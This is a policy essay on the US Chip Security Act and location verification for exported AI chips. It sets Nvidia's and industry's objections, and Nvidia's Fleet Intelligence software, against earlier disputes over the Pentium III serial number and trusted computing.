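Reber also rejects the comparison with "find my phone" and remote wiping, which supporters of chip controls sometimes cite as models. He says those are optional software features under the user's control, unlike a hardware backdoor. Some American states have required anti-theft locks on phones, but there too the owner decides when to use the lock. Reber contrasts hardware backdoors with the software Nvidia does support, which he says is open and transparent and runs "with the user's knowledge and consent". Nvidia's later products can be tested against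 that description.

The post does not discuss location verification, and comes closest with the word "spyware" in its title. This is a large omission because a location check was the main requirement of the bill then before Congress. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reported that the bill would not mandate kill switches, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* noted that timing a chip's replies requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor.

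Still, Reber had some reason to worry about kill switches, because the study that the May 2025 bill ordered could have led to a requirement for them. Transformer also suggests a commercial reason for treating the two kinds of control as one problem. A foreign customer may distrust a chip that reports its location as much as one suspected of containing a backdoor, and Nvidia could lose the sale either way.

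### Attacks on hospitals and other critical systems

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, addressed location checks directly. It has ties to the industry. It publishes filings on its website by the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group that signed the trade associations' 2025 letter against the bill. But it has also opposed government access to encrypted data, including in comments on Britain's surveillance law, so its position on chips is consistent with its earlier work.

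Luke O'Grady, who wrote the Center's analysis of the 2025 bill, points out that manufacturers sell the same chips at home and abroad, so a mechanism built to catch smugglers in Malaysia would also be in chips used by the US military, American hospitals and allied governments. An attacker who found a flaw in it might learn where those chips were or, if the mechanism could also disable chips, shut them down. People could die if a hospital's systems had no adequate backup. Chips stay in use for years, so even if Congress later improved the rules, older chips would still have the original flaw.

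A kill switch is dangerous for the reasons Reber gives, but O'Grady goes too far when he says that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing one. The passage he cites, section 4(b) of the Senate bill, ordered a study. He points to two reports from January 2024 as evidence that a requirement might follow. RAND, a research organisation, had described chips that would need a new licence after a limited amount of processing, and chips that could communicate only with a fixed set of other chips. The Center for a New American Security had called for similar mechanisms and, by O'Grady's account, for users to report processing data to manufacturers. These reports show that the idea had serious advocates, but not that Congress had adopted it. The June 2026 amendment dropped the language about modifying chips.

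His worry about location data is weaker. In a timing check, the server works out the distance, so an attacker who wanted a list of locations would probably target the server's records instead of the chips. The June 2026 amendment also exempts chips inside the United States, so manufacturers could leave the mechanism out of those chips if they supplied it as software or firmware, though shipping one version everywhere might be cheaper.

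O'Grady also doubts that location checks would work. He says that people can easily fake a location that a device reports or one inferred from the layout of the network, and that timing methods are often too unreliable to find a precise position. He adds that even an accurate location might not reveal much, because a server in Singapore could belong to Google or to a Chinese shell company. He is right that a location check cannot identify the person using a chip. But the imprecision of timing methods also undermines his first worry. An estimate that a chip is somewhere in Malaysia would be little use to someone planning an attack on a hospital, though it might be enough to show that the chip was not in China.

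Like Reber, O'Grady cites Clipper and misdescribes its flaw, writing that it "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor". Blaze's method let users block the government's access. The tapping of the Greek prime minister would have supported O'Grady's point much better.

### The trade associations' objections

In July 2025 seven trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill. Before Congress passed any requirement, they wanted NIST to lead a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process", as quoted by Transformer. They said that demonstrations in controlled settings could not show how a system would perform across tens of millions of chips and servers, or against people trying to defeat it. Some data centres have no internet connection, for security reasons, so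 their chips could not respond to a ping. The associations preferred that enforcement agencies get more money first.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, called one of these demands a Catch-22. The associations wanted the technology validated at "global deployment scale" before Congress required it, but without a requirement companies had little reason to deploy it globally. A middle course was to start with a few thousand chips in one or two countries and expand from there. The objection about disconnected data centres was sound, and the June 2026 amendment largely resolves it by allowing on-site audits.

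The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) describes the mandate as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In the statement, issued on 3 March 2026, about three weeks before the committee approved its reworked text, SIA president John Neuffer opposed "blanket mandates" for such on-chip mechanisms. The June amendment would also accept inspections and companies' own attestations, so the description "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" no longer covers everything that would satisfy the bill, though it still applies to the pings.

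Neuffer also warned that rushed security features could damage global trust in American chips. This argument does not depend on whether the engineering works. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece from the same month, makes it most clearly, accepting that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are but arguing that a government mandate would make it look as though Washington was tightening its control over American AI technology. On this view, a mandate could do damage even if the same software would be harmless when customers chose it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from a Washington think tank, raised a similar concern about trust but noted that the draft bill avoided mandatory kill switches.

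In November 2026 industry executives were still predicting that mandatory tracking would discourage export deals, according to the Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Trade groups said that Chinese competitors would gain. However, six other companies told congressional leaders in a June 2026 letter that better verification would bring faster export approvals and more sales, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. These forecasts all come from people with a financial interest in the outcome, and no country has yet imposed a requirement that would test them.

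### Nvidia's own location software

Four months after Reber's post, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could estimate where its chips were. Customers could choose whether to install it. It would time the chips' communication with Nvidia's servers, and an Nvidia official said the estimate would be about as good as those of other internet-based services, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed that the tool could show which country a chip was in but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

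Nvidia published its own description of the software the next day. It presented the software as a way for data centres to monitor temperature, power use and errors, and did not mention smuggling. Nvidia said the service was opt-in and could read data from the chips but not change their settings. It also said that its GPUs did not have "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

Nvidia released the product, called Fleet Intelligence, to all data-centre customers in May 2026. The owner installs a small program, the agent, on each server. According to a technical post by Nvidia, the agent sends data about the machine, such as how busy each GPU is, to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the service also uses remote attestation to check that each GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware.

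Any reliable location check also depends on this check, which Fleet Intelligence offers only for Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but cannot attest them. Hopper's hardware does not seem to be the obstacle, since Transformer mentions a successful demonstration of timing-based location checks on H100s.

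Representative Foster said, in an account published in November 2026, that Nvidia's staff had told him privately they could comply with the Chip Security Act. Infobae reports that he recalled their reaction as, in effect, "yes, of course we can do it". He said he had not asked why the company did not adopt tracking voluntarily. This is one politician's memory of unrecorded conversations about a bill he co-sponsors, but it fits the other evidence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and Nvidia was already giving such software away by the time Foster spoke. A rough location check therefore seems feasible, but one that has to withstand smugglers trying to fool it is better described as untested.

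The software became less optional in November 2026. Early that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to its chips. Enrolment was still voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

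On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", according to Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*. Neoclouds specialise in renting out computing power for AI. The tool would let these customers verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia announced this a day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress about smuggling.

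According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a substantial trial, but fewer than the hundreds of thousands of GPUs in Nvidia's own cloud, and the number covered does not show how well the tool detects diversion. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave neither a starting date nor a method for checking location during audits. Nvidia has also not disclosed any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

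Nvidia also changed its account of chip smuggling. In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). At the same hearing he described Fleet Intelligence as a technology for detecting and preventing chip smuggling, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*. A year before, Nvidia had advertised it as a way to keep data centres running smoothly.

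### Does the requirement pass Nvidia's own test?

Reber's test was whether software is open and runs with the user's knowledge and consent. He also rejected the comparison with phones, stressing that phone features were optional and under the user's control. Fleet Intelligence met that standard when Nvidia announced it in December 2025. Software that a foreign cloud company must run to buy Nvidia's chips less clearly meets it.

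The cloud company will certainly know about the agent, because Nvidia announced the requirement publicly and has published the agent's code. The customers who rent the GPUs from the cloud company may not know that the agent records how heavily they use them. Nvidia says the agent collects only data about the machine and its state, which would exclude customers' files and models.

Whether cloud companies consent is more doubtful. They can refuse the software by refusing the chips, but Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, so many companies would find that very difficult. If agreeing to a contract counts as consent even when the buyer dislikes the conditions, then a foreign company that bought a chip covered by the Chip Security Act would be consenting too, because it would know about the law before it placed the order. So would a driver whose contract mentioned the dealer's remote control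 for the parking brake, and Reber clearly would not have accepted that. Either the new requirement fails his test, or the test permits much of what Nvidia has opposed.

Nvidia's best answer is that Reber was attacking kill switches and permanent hardware controls, and that Fleet Intelligence is neither. The owner installs the agent, can inspect its code and can remove it. The agent cannot change how a GPU works. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*, Nvidia told Reuters that no feature of its GPUs lets the company or anyone else disable them remotely. Someone who broke into the cloud service could learn a lot about a company's chips but could not use the service to switch them off. An attacker who replaced the agent with a malicious version might do more harm, as with any program that runs on a server. The requirement also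 applies to a particular kind of business abroad, not to hospitals, and if something went wrong, Nvidia could withdraw it much faster than a government could change a law.

This is a good answer on kill switches, and it fits Nvidia's statement, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, that it does not install "secret tracking devices". But most of it would also defend the location pings in the Chip Security Act. Those pings could run as software, would not need any power to disable a chip, and would apply only to exported chips. The remaining objection is to a government mandate, and it is weaker than it was because Nvidia's own requirement is meant to supply information for US government audits. A foreign buyer who distrusts Washington may not care much whether a law or a sales contract requires that information.

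Software that the owner can remove is poor protection against an owner who wants to cheat. He could uninstall the agent, move the chips to China and blame a network fault for the missing data. A regulator who wanted the "significant confidence" mentioned in the June 2026 amendment might therefore insist on firmware that the owner cannot remove, which would be closer to what Reber warned about. Foster wants to go further. Infobae reports that he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. Reber's argument about single points of failure would apply fully to that proposal.

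## Digital-rights groups and earlier fights over identity built into hardware

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which forwarded most of the public comments on Clipper, does not appear to have taken a position on the Chip Security Act. Nor do the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Fight for the Future or the Internet Society. The comparison with Clipper has come mainly from Nvidia and a policy group with industry ties.

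Several of these groups did fight two earlier features that gave computer hardware an identity: the serial number that Intel put in its Pentium III processor in 1999, and "trusted computing", which uses a chip to verify the software on a computer. Both resemble a location check more than Clipper did, because neither gave anyone a key to other people's messages.

### What the groups have said about related rules

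In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who might be training a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. CDT (2024) supported the aim but thought the reports would break the Stored Communications Act, under which the government normally needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to get a cloud customer's details. It also worried that companies would probably ask customers for a passport or green card to prove they were American, and keep copies for auditors, even when the customers were journalists or dissidents. Companies would keep foreign customers' payment card numbers and internet addresses for two years after the customers stopped using their accounts.

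The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and civil-society organisations, made a similar complaint in *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service*. The coalition expected the stored data to attract hackers and government demands.

These objections are about the people who rent chips. They would apply to a usage report that named a customer, but much less to a message showing that a chip is still in Malaysia. Some opponents of location checks would prefer the kind of monitoring that worried CDT. Joseph Hoefer, a Washington government-relations strategist, opposes location tracking in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) on much the same grounds as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. He wants the government to focus instead on who acquires the chips and how they use them, with stricter customer vetting and more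 monitoring of cloud infrastructure. This is one reason not to treat the industry's criticism as a digital-rights position.

The Free Software Foundation has come closest to the subject, though it was discussing AI models rather than chips. In September 2026 California's governor asked experts to consider requiring an emergency shut-off for the most advanced models. According to FOSS Force's *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches* (2026), the foundation's campaigns manager, Greg Farough, objected to leaving a kill switch with the companies that supply the models, but not to the switch itself. He also did not trust even a well-meaning independent body to verify it.

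EFF's recent work on location privacy is about tracking people. *Privacy on the Map (Part 2)* (Alajaji, 2026) discusses state laws against an industry that profits from following individuals' movements. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who helped write the 1997 report against key escrow, posted the news of China's accusation against Nvidia in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) without giving an opinion.

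The groups' silence does not show that they approve of the bill, since they may regard foreign data centres as outside their field or may have had more urgent things to do. Still, the bill has been public for eighteen months, and if it threatened ordinary users as Clipper did, at least one group would probably have objected by now.

### The Pentium III serial number

In January 1999 Intel, which made about 85% of the world's computer processors, announced that every Pentium III would carry a unique number. The first 32 of its 96 bits gave the type of processor, and the other 64 identified the individual chip. Any program could read the number with an ordinary processor instruction. Intel expected companies to use it to track their computers, and online shops to use it as an extra check on who was buying.

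The number revealed nothing about a user's files, but every website that requested it would have received the same one. Websites already recognised returning visitors by using small identifying files called cookies, but one site's cookies were useless to another. In the ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999), Barry Steinhardt compared the new number to a Social Security number that would follow people around the internet. If someone used her real name on one site and a pseudonym on another, the two sites could compare numbers and find that both names came from the same computer. Brian Gladman, a British security specialist, pointed out in *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature* (1999) that this could endanger people who criticised their governments under false names.

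EPIC, Privacy International and Junkbusters, a small lobby group, organised a boycott under the slogan "Big Brother Inside". Users could turn the number off, but it came back on whenever they restarted the computer. In response, Intel offered software to keep it off by default. According to CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999), Junkbusters' president, Jason Catlett, called this "sleight of hand" because PC makers, not Intel, decided how the machines were configured when they left the factory. Intel replied that every PC maker would have the software.

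Gladman found a gap in this arrangement. Under Intel's recommendations, the number would be readable at startup, and the software would turn it off only once Windows was loading. Any installed program could run in between and read the number, even if the owner had chosen to turn it off. The German magazine *c't* reported in February that software could switch the number back on. Intel disputed this in a document for PC makers that The Register (2000) published, saying that the magazine had only suggested it was possible.

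The ACLU, CDT and two consumer groups objected to Intel's processor serial number even if it was off by default. They told the company's chief executive that people might have to identify themselves to take part in online life. This seems to me the strongest complaint, because users have little choice about a feature if the websites they need require it.

CDT and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse asked the Federal Trade Commission to halt shipments of the chip, according to Tech Monitor. Computerworld New Zealand's *Pentium III serial number protest gains* reported a further filing in which CDT, Consumer Action and the Gay and Lesbian Alliance Against Defamation alleged unfair and deceptive trade practices.

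Intel abandoned the processor serial number the following year. An unnamed Intel source told the Wired reporter Declan McCullagh that the company would leave the number out of its next processor because the benefits did not outweigh the "bad rep" (*Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip*, 2000). A week later Intel confirmed the decision but denied that privacy groups had forced it, according to The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000). Microsoft said that it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had. The bad reputation and the lack of use probably both contributed to the decision, and Intel lost little by dropping the feature. A chipmaker could not drop a location check so easily if the law required one.

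Schneier thought the processor number was useless for security. In *Intel's Processor ID* (1999), he imagined a shop that had to accept whatever identity number a customer recited, without seeing the card. A website would be in the same position because altered software could send it any number. He compared the number to Clipper because criminals would get around it and everyone else would lose some privacy.

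He saw one good use for the number, tracing stolen processors. Thieves were hijacking lorries full of Pentium IIs, and he thought a public list of stolen chips would destroy the market for them, much as vehicle identification numbers help buyers avoid stolen cars. Of the arguments made in the 1999 dispute, this comes closest to a case for today's controls. But the list would work only if buyers wanted to avoid stolen goods. A Chinese laboratory that buys smuggled AI chips generally knows they are smuggled, so it would have no reason to consult a list.

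### Trusted computing

When Intel dropped the serial number, it pointed to better technologies from the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, an industry group it belonged to. The alliance designed an extra chip for PCs that held a secret key and later became known as the trusted platform module. Unlike the Pentium III, the module could prove its identity by signing a message. It could also provide evidence of what software the computer was running.

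To do this it keeps a running record as the computer starts. Each program takes a fingerprint, *m*, of the next program before running it, and sends the fingerprint to the module. The module combines it with the value it already holds, *p*:

*p*(new) = H(*p*(old), *m*)

H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that is impractical to reverse. The final value depends on every program in the chain and their order. If the owner replaces a program, the value changes, and she cannot restore the original value while the altered program is in the chain. A remote server can request the module's signature on *p*, an early form of the remote attestation used to check AI chips.

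The module does not stop any program from running, but a bank or film company can put pressure on a computer's owner by refusing to deal with a machine whose value of *p* it does not recognise.

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer who also co-wrote the 1997 report, became the best-known critic of the plan. In an FAQ first published in 2002, he argued that trusted computing would transfer control of a PC from its owner to the companies that wrote its software. A word processor, for example, could encrypt documents so that no rival program could open them, making it very expensive for a business to change suppliers. The same technology could enforce censorship if a court or government ordered software companies to make a document unreadable. Anderson also disliked the name, because to a security engineer a "trusted" component is one that can break your security, whether or not you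 have good reason to trust it.

His forecast about PCs was too gloomy. Most new PCs now contain a trusted platform module, and Windows 11 officially requires one, but people mainly use it to protect encrypted disks and can still install whatever software they like. Phones have come closer to what he feared. Some banking apps won't run on an Android phone if its owner has replaced the operating system, even with a more secure one.

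Supporters of AI chip controls cite some of the same products as encouraging precedents. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024), which estimated the number of smuggled chips, mentions the iPhone's hardware protections, which block unauthorised apps, and Google's remote checks on chips in its own data centres. Both show that the technology works on a large scale. But Google checks its own property, whereas Apple enforces its rules on a phone that someone else has bought. The iPhone is therefore the closer precedent for a government check, and also a good example of what Anderson was complaining about.

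### EFF's owner override and the engineers' reply

In *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (2003), EFF staff technologist Seth Schoen welcomed several of the features proposed for trusted computing, such as keeping programs out of one another's memory. He objected to remote attestation because it did not distinguish changes made by the owner from changes made by a virus. A bank could use it to require one company's web browser, and customers could no longer get in by making a different browser imitate the approved one.

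Schoen proposed an "owner override", which would let an owner who was physically at the computer choose what description of its software the module signed, even if the description was false. If a virus alters Alice's operating system, it cannot press the button that triggers the override, so the module reports the change and her bank can warn her. If Alice has changed her browser herself, she can use the override to have the module report the approved one.

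The industry did not adopt the override, which was designed to keep attestation useful for detecting intruders while preventing outsiders from using it to enforce rules against a computer's owner. An online game could not have relied on attestation to keep out cheats, because they own their computers too. An employer would have lost nothing, because it owns its employees' work computers and would have controlled the override.

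Engineers addressed the fear that the module would become another serial number. In the original design, a computer could use a different temporary key with each website, but an outside organisation had to certify every key and could see which module had requested it. If that organisation shared its records, websites could link the keys. Ernie Brickell of Intel, Jan Camenisch of IBM and Liqun Chen of Hewlett-Packard solved this with *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (2004), which the industry built into the next version of the module.

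In their scheme the module creates a secret number, *f*, and an issuer certifies it without learning what it is. When a website asks for proof, the module uses a zero-knowledge proof, a way of proving a statement without revealing anything else, to show that it holds a certified secret. It also sends a pseudonym:

*N* = *z*^*f* mod *q*

Here *q* is a large prime number and "mod *q*" means the remainder after dividing by it. A website that always uses the same *z* can recognise a returning computer because it sees the same *N* each time. It cannot link the visits if it uses a random *z* each time. Two websites that use different values of *z* cannot tell that they have seen the same module, even with the issuer's help. If someone extracts *f* from a module and publishes it, websites can compute *z*^*f* and reject any reply that matches.

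Anonymous attestation addresses the complaint about tracking, but it doesn't help an owner who wants to run unapproved software. The module still reports *p* accurately to the website, without revealing whose module it is.

The method could also help enforce export controls. A regulator could give every data centre the same *z* for a day, so that each chip produced exactly one pseudonym and nobody could count it at two sites. If a site had a licence for 10,000 chips and only 9,960 pseudonyms appeared, 40 chips would be unaccounted for. Changing *z* daily would prevent anyone from tracking an individual chip over time. But investigators would not know which 40 chips were missing, so they could not match them to serial numbers found in China. The method would also do little for the privacy of an owner with a single chip, whose address would identify it anyway.

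### When the owner is a data-centre company

The Pentium III serial number threatened privacy because a home computer was usually used by one person or one family. An AI chip in a data centre may serve thousands of people in a day, and its location reveals almost nothing about any of them. Its owner is a company that has lawyers and already keeps an inventory. Even Gladman accepted that a serial number would help companies manage their computers. His organisation objected to Intel taking the decision away from the computers' owners, not to the number in principle.

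Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues for treating chips as ordinary regulated goods. It defends Plan A, a proposal under which the United States and China would both know where all AI chips are. It compares the plan to the rules on addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and submit to inspections. On this view, the burden falls on businesses, and talk of a surveillance state is exaggerated.

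The comparison is reasonable, but it also supports the other side's argument. According to the blog, a pharmacy must enter each sale of these medicines in a database that every doctor in the state can consult, so rules that apply to businesses also create a record of individual patients.

Something similar could happen to customers who rent chips from a cloud company. Suppose a usage log shows that a chip did an unusually large amount of computation between Monday and Thursday. Even if the log names no one, anyone who also has the company's billing records can look up who rented the chip on those days and so identify who ran the job. A location log on its own would reveal far less, only that the chip had stayed where it was.

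Cloud companies also have new reasons to find out who their customers are. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, Nvidia now requires its partners to provide 51% of their services to non-Chinese clients. A partner can hardly show that it meets this target without sorting its customers by nationality. This doesn't depend on anything in the chip, but it raises CDT's worries about identity documents again.

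Small owners are in a different position from tenants. A university laboratory or a start-up abroad might own a handful of data-centre chips, and Commerce's optional register of chips would list their location and current user. For a company with one employee, that is close to a record about a person. The June 2026 amendment dropped gaming cards, which excluded most of the individuals who might have had a complaint like the one made in 1999.

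### Could an owner override a check meant to bind the owner?

EFF designed the override to stop outsiders from enforcing rules against a computer's owner. Export controls are such rules, so the override seems incompatible with enforcing them, though the two could coexist in one narrow case.

Schoen's override let an owner misreport her software. A timed location check depends instead on how quickly the chip can sign a number it has never seen before. If the root of trust keeps the secret key away from the firmware, lying about the firmware would not help a chip in Shenzhen answer a server in Kuala Lumpur any sooner. An owner could have the right to run her own software, and even to lie about it, and the check would still limit how far away the chip could be. She could not have the right to copy the key or let another machine use it, because then the check would prove nothing. If altered firmware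 could reach the key, the regulator would also need an honest account of the firmware, so the owner could not keep the right to misreport it.

Letting owners override the controls would not work for usage reporting, because an owner who could replace the firmware unnoticed could make the chip report only half the work it had done. It would also not work for remote off-switches, because a government would want a switch that the owner could not override.

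Another possibility is to let owners refuse to answer but not to lie. The Pentium III's off switch worked this way, at least in theory. How much freedom this gives an owner depends on the penalty for refusing. If she can accept an inspection instead, she has a real choice. The June 2026 amendment would allow that, although Commerce, not the owner, would decide. CNAS's January report (2024) proposed renewable chip licences, which would be much harsher because the manufacturer or regulator could withhold a licence if the user refused a legally required check.

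The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes mechanisms for AI chips that would be fully open source, so that anyone could audit them, but that not even a government could tamper with. An owner could then confirm that the mechanism did only what its designers said. This openness would meet much of the objection to secret backdoors, but it would not satisfy Schoen, because the owner would still be unable to overrule the mechanism.

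## The supporters' case that checking a chip's location is not a backdoor

Supporters of the Chip Security Act think the comparison with Clipper is wrong because Clipper gave the government a way to listen to calls, whereas a location check shows roughly where a machine is. The bill's sponsors and several think tanks have made this argument. The most detailed version is *The Chip Security Act*, a point-by-point reply to critics by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of an AI safety research group.

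### What the supporters argue

The sponsors start with enforcement. Bill Foster, a former physicist and chip designer now in Congress, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology needed for location checks. In the same report, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said that BIS had no idea which exported chips to investigate first. He said a country-level check would let the bureau separate the chips that smugglers almost certainly had not touched from those that deserved a closer look. Because its main purpose would be to help inspectors decide where to go, such a check would be useful even if it missed some smugglers.

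The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours new technology, emphasises in *The Chip Security Act* (2025) how little the bill would require of companies. They could check a chip's location through on-site inspections or a firmware update that lets the chip exchange timed messages with a dozen or more landmark servers. The foundation puts the second method's median accuracy at about 60 miles. It expects opponents to describe the bill as a plan for GPS tracking, geofencing or kill switches, "when it does nothing of the kind".

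Autumn Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that the bill preserves privacy. Companies would have to detect and report possible diversion, but would not have to hand over trade secrets or customers' data. The chip's root of trust could confirm its location without sending anything else. Dorsey also compares the check to following a pizza delivery or an Uber on a phone. The comparison is less reassuring than she intends, because a chip's owner would be in the position of the driver being tracked, not the customer.

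The Action Fund defines a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access to a system. But it also calls the Clipper chip a backdoor, as Nvidia's David Reber does, even though Clipper was publicly known.

The Action Fund does better when it compares the two technologies directly. It draws three distinctions:

1. Clipper required new cryptographic hardware, but a software update could add location pings to existing chips.
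2. Clipper's purpose was to let the government read private communications. Ping software could not see a customer's models, data or computations.
3. Clipper was a classified government programme with a secret cipher. Companies would run the location checks openly and notify the government only after confirming a diversion.

The distinction about content is almost entirely correct. The one about hardware is true but matters less than the Action Fund suggests, and the one about openness and company control is only partly true.

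### What a location check can read

Every Clipper call carried an encrypted copy of its own session key. From a location ping, the server's operator learns which chip answered, what firmware it was running and how long the answer took, but the reply contains no key to the customer's files, even in encrypted form. A thief who copied every record on the landmark server might learn where chips were, but would have no conversations or models to decrypt. This would be true even if the government ran the servers, or ran them badly, so the distinction does not depend on trusting the operator.

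The Action Fund points out that location pings would reuse the remote attestation that Nvidia sells for "confidential computing", in which customers check that a chip is genuine before they send it sensitive data. A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key to fake its location could also sell the key to someone who wanted to impersonate the chip and collect that data. This weakness already exists, but location checks would give smugglers a new reason to attack the key. A separate key for location might reduce the risk, although both keys would probably sit in the same protected part of the chip.

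The Action Fund's claim covers only location software. The Senate's bill of May 2025 would also have ordered a study of "workload verification methods", and CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes chips that could report how much computation a developer used or what type of training data. The chips would not need to report the data itself, but the type of data is a fact about the customer's work, and a location check reveals no such facts. Supporters of usage reporting would have to show separately that their design kept these facts private.

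### The data that operators already collect

The Action Fund adds that a chip's location reveals much less than the data companies already gather. Data-centre operators record each GPU's power use and temperature, and changes in power use could show when a company trains its models. The Action Fund argues that if companies may collect this data to improve their profits, it is reasonable to check, for national security, that a chip is still within a 50-mile radius.

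Supporters could strengthen their case by pointing to the original bill, which required exporters to report chips found somewhere other than the location in the licence application. The government already has the approved location of licensed chips, so it learns from a successful check only that the chips are still there.

The comparison with power readings is weaker, because an operator that reads its own meters discloses nothing to outsiders. Customers who use Fleet Intelligence already send such readings to Nvidia, so a rough location would add little to what the company knows about them. But if an owner keeps its records in-house, a ping would give an outsider new information, though only a little.

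The argument also poses a problem for supporters of location checks who want usage reporting too. If power readings can reveal a company's training schedule, a government that received detailed usage reports could probably work it out as well.

### Why software matters less than it seems

Location pings probably do not need new hardware. Engineers have already demonstrated them on Nvidia's H100, and the June 2026 amendment would not direct Commerce to require physical changes for location verification. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found in September that pings would be the least expensive of the bill's options, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

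But Clipper was dangerous because of its escrowed keys, not because it was hardware. A program that sent copies of its session keys to the government would have been just as dangerous, and the experts who attacked key escrow in 1997 also criticized software schemes. Pings depend on hardware too, since they use a secret key that the manufacturer has already put in the chip for other reasons.

One advantage of software is that the manufacturer can repair or withdraw it, which answers Reber's complaint about permanent flaws. But the same flexibility should worry a cautious buyer. The Foundation for American Innovation hopes that a firmware update could locate chips that Nvidia has already exported. If an update can add a location check after the sale, a later one could add a usage report, and the buyer would have agreed to neither when it bought the chip.

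The update would also do little to find chips that are already in China, since their owners have no reason to install it. It might help indirectly, because if most honest owners installed it, investigators could concentrate on the chips that never responded.

Software also may not be enough. The foundation concedes that software is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would probably need much more research. It thinks pings would still deter large smuggling operations, because smugglers would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips. If they managed that, the obvious next step would be to put the check in the hardware, and the Action Fund's first distinction would no longer apply.

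### Who runs the check and who sees the results

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the location data "stays with companies unless there's a problem to report". Its shorter explainer, *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, also stresses that companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are.

The bill never guaranteed this. The original Senate text let Commerce verify the ownership and location of any exported chip "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate", and the June 2026 amendment keeps that power. Commerce could also demand the information it needed for its optional register of chips and their users. It would not have to suspect diversion first, and the amendment does not mention a court order. Clipper's rules were stricter on paper, because investigators had to certify their legal authority and obtain parts of the decryption key from two agencies. A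 lighter procedure may be reasonable when the government learns a chip's location and a customer's name instead of the contents of a conversation, but it is still hard to call the process "company-controlled".

Nvidia's announcement of 30 November 2026 weakened the claim further. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes the company as saying that foreign neoclouds will have to use Fleet Intelligence to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". An audit does not require a confirmed diversion, so the government may see location data from companies that have done nothing wrong. The requirement is a condition of Nvidia's sales, not a provision of the Act, and the Action Fund could not have considered it in 2025. But it shows how a company-run check may work in practice, with Nvidia collecting the data and Commerce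 inspecting it.

Some of the bill's supporters in Congress also care less than the Action Fund about keeping the government out. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who backs the bill, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. By "we" she presumably meant the government, not Nvidia.

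The Action Fund has a stronger case when it says that agencies would get no real-time feed. The bill does not require one, and an occasional audit is much less intrusive. But Commerce's power to verify locations in any manner it thinks appropriate might be broad enough to allow a real-time feed.

The word "companies" also covers firms with different interests. The Action Fund expects the chip's owner to control the ping software. Unless that control is limited, the check works only if the owner is honest, as is the case with Fleet Intelligence.

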